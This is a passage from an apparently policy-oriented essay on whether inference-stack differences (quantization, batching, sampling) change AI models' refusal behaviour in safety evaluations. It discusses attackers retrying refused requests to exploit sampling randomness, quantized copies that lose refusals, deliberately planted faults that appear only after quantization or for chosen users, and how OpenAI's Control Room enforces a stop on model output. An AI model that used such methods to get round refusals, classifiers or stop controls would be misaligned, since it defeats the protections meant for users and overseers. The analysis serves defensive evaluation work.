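The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers against Appendix 3.2. It listed test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as examples of what to adapt. These choices affect how much a model can do in a test, but a developer could report all of them without naming the inference engine or the number format.

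The Code asks developers to consider the software around the model but leaves them to decide whether a change of engine or precision matters. Its safety chapter also applies only to model developers, not to an independent company that quantizes and hosts an open model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require inference providers, among others, to secure the systems they control. That would help against intruders, but a host with secure servers could still serve a copy that refuses less often than the original model.

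### How much the inference stack matters

There is a good argument that evaluators should worry about random sampling before batching. Across Larsen's 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 18% to 28% of harmful prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. That is over 100 times the 0.16% that Kadadekar attributed to batching. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Larsen counted any change among three labels over 20 answers and relied on an AI judge, while Kadadekar checked the flagged cases by hand. But even after a large correction, random sampling would still have the bigger effect.

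Random sampling also helps attackers, who can retry a request that the model refused. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The choice of model and the attacker's wording can matter even more. In the jailbreak tests by Pape and colleagues, for example, changing the model affected the attackers' success rate far more than changing the engine did.

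Many known stack faults also visibly reduce quality. Users of Claude and Codex noticed foreign characters and broken code, and most bug reports about inference engines describe crashes. On this view, an operator who monitors quality will usually catch a serious fault before it does much harm, so a safety team with limited time should spend it testing more prompts and stronger attacks.

This argument is convincing for ordinary rounding drift, though Larsen's own data suggest that drift may be more common than 0.16%. With greedy decoding, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts got different labels across five runs. Larsen attributes this to floating-point differences and inconsistent judging. At least 9 of the 81 changes in Qwen 2.5 7B came from the judge alone, but the study doesn't establish how many of the others were real changes in behaviour.

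The argument is weaker for other differences between stacks. Quality monitoring would have missed the lost refusals in the small quantized models described earlier. Evaluators can measure the variation from random sampling by taking more answers from the reference stack, but more answers won't reveal a fault that exists only on the deployed stack.

Stack faults can also affect many users or several safeguards at once. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 100, and a separate classifier misses one harmful answer in 100. If the failures are independent, one harmful request in 10,000 produces a harmful answer that reaches the user. If both models run on the same engine and one faulty kernel weakens both, that calculation no longer holds, and the true rate could be far higher.

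Some safeguards are part of the inference stack. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The inference infrastructure enforces the stop, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay comes from a cache that stores the result of each permission check. OpenAI also stops the output of frontier models in research if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is a sensible design, but engineers have to test the stop mechanism on the running system because an evaluation of the weights can't show whether it works.

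Deliberate faults are the hardest to dismiss as small because, as described earlier, an attacker can make them appear only after quantization or only for a few chosen users. An average rate measured on ordinary prompts gives little information about such faults. A safety team that downloads weights from a publisher it doesn't fully trust has reason to test the exact file and software it will deploy, even if rounding drift has almost no effect on refusals.
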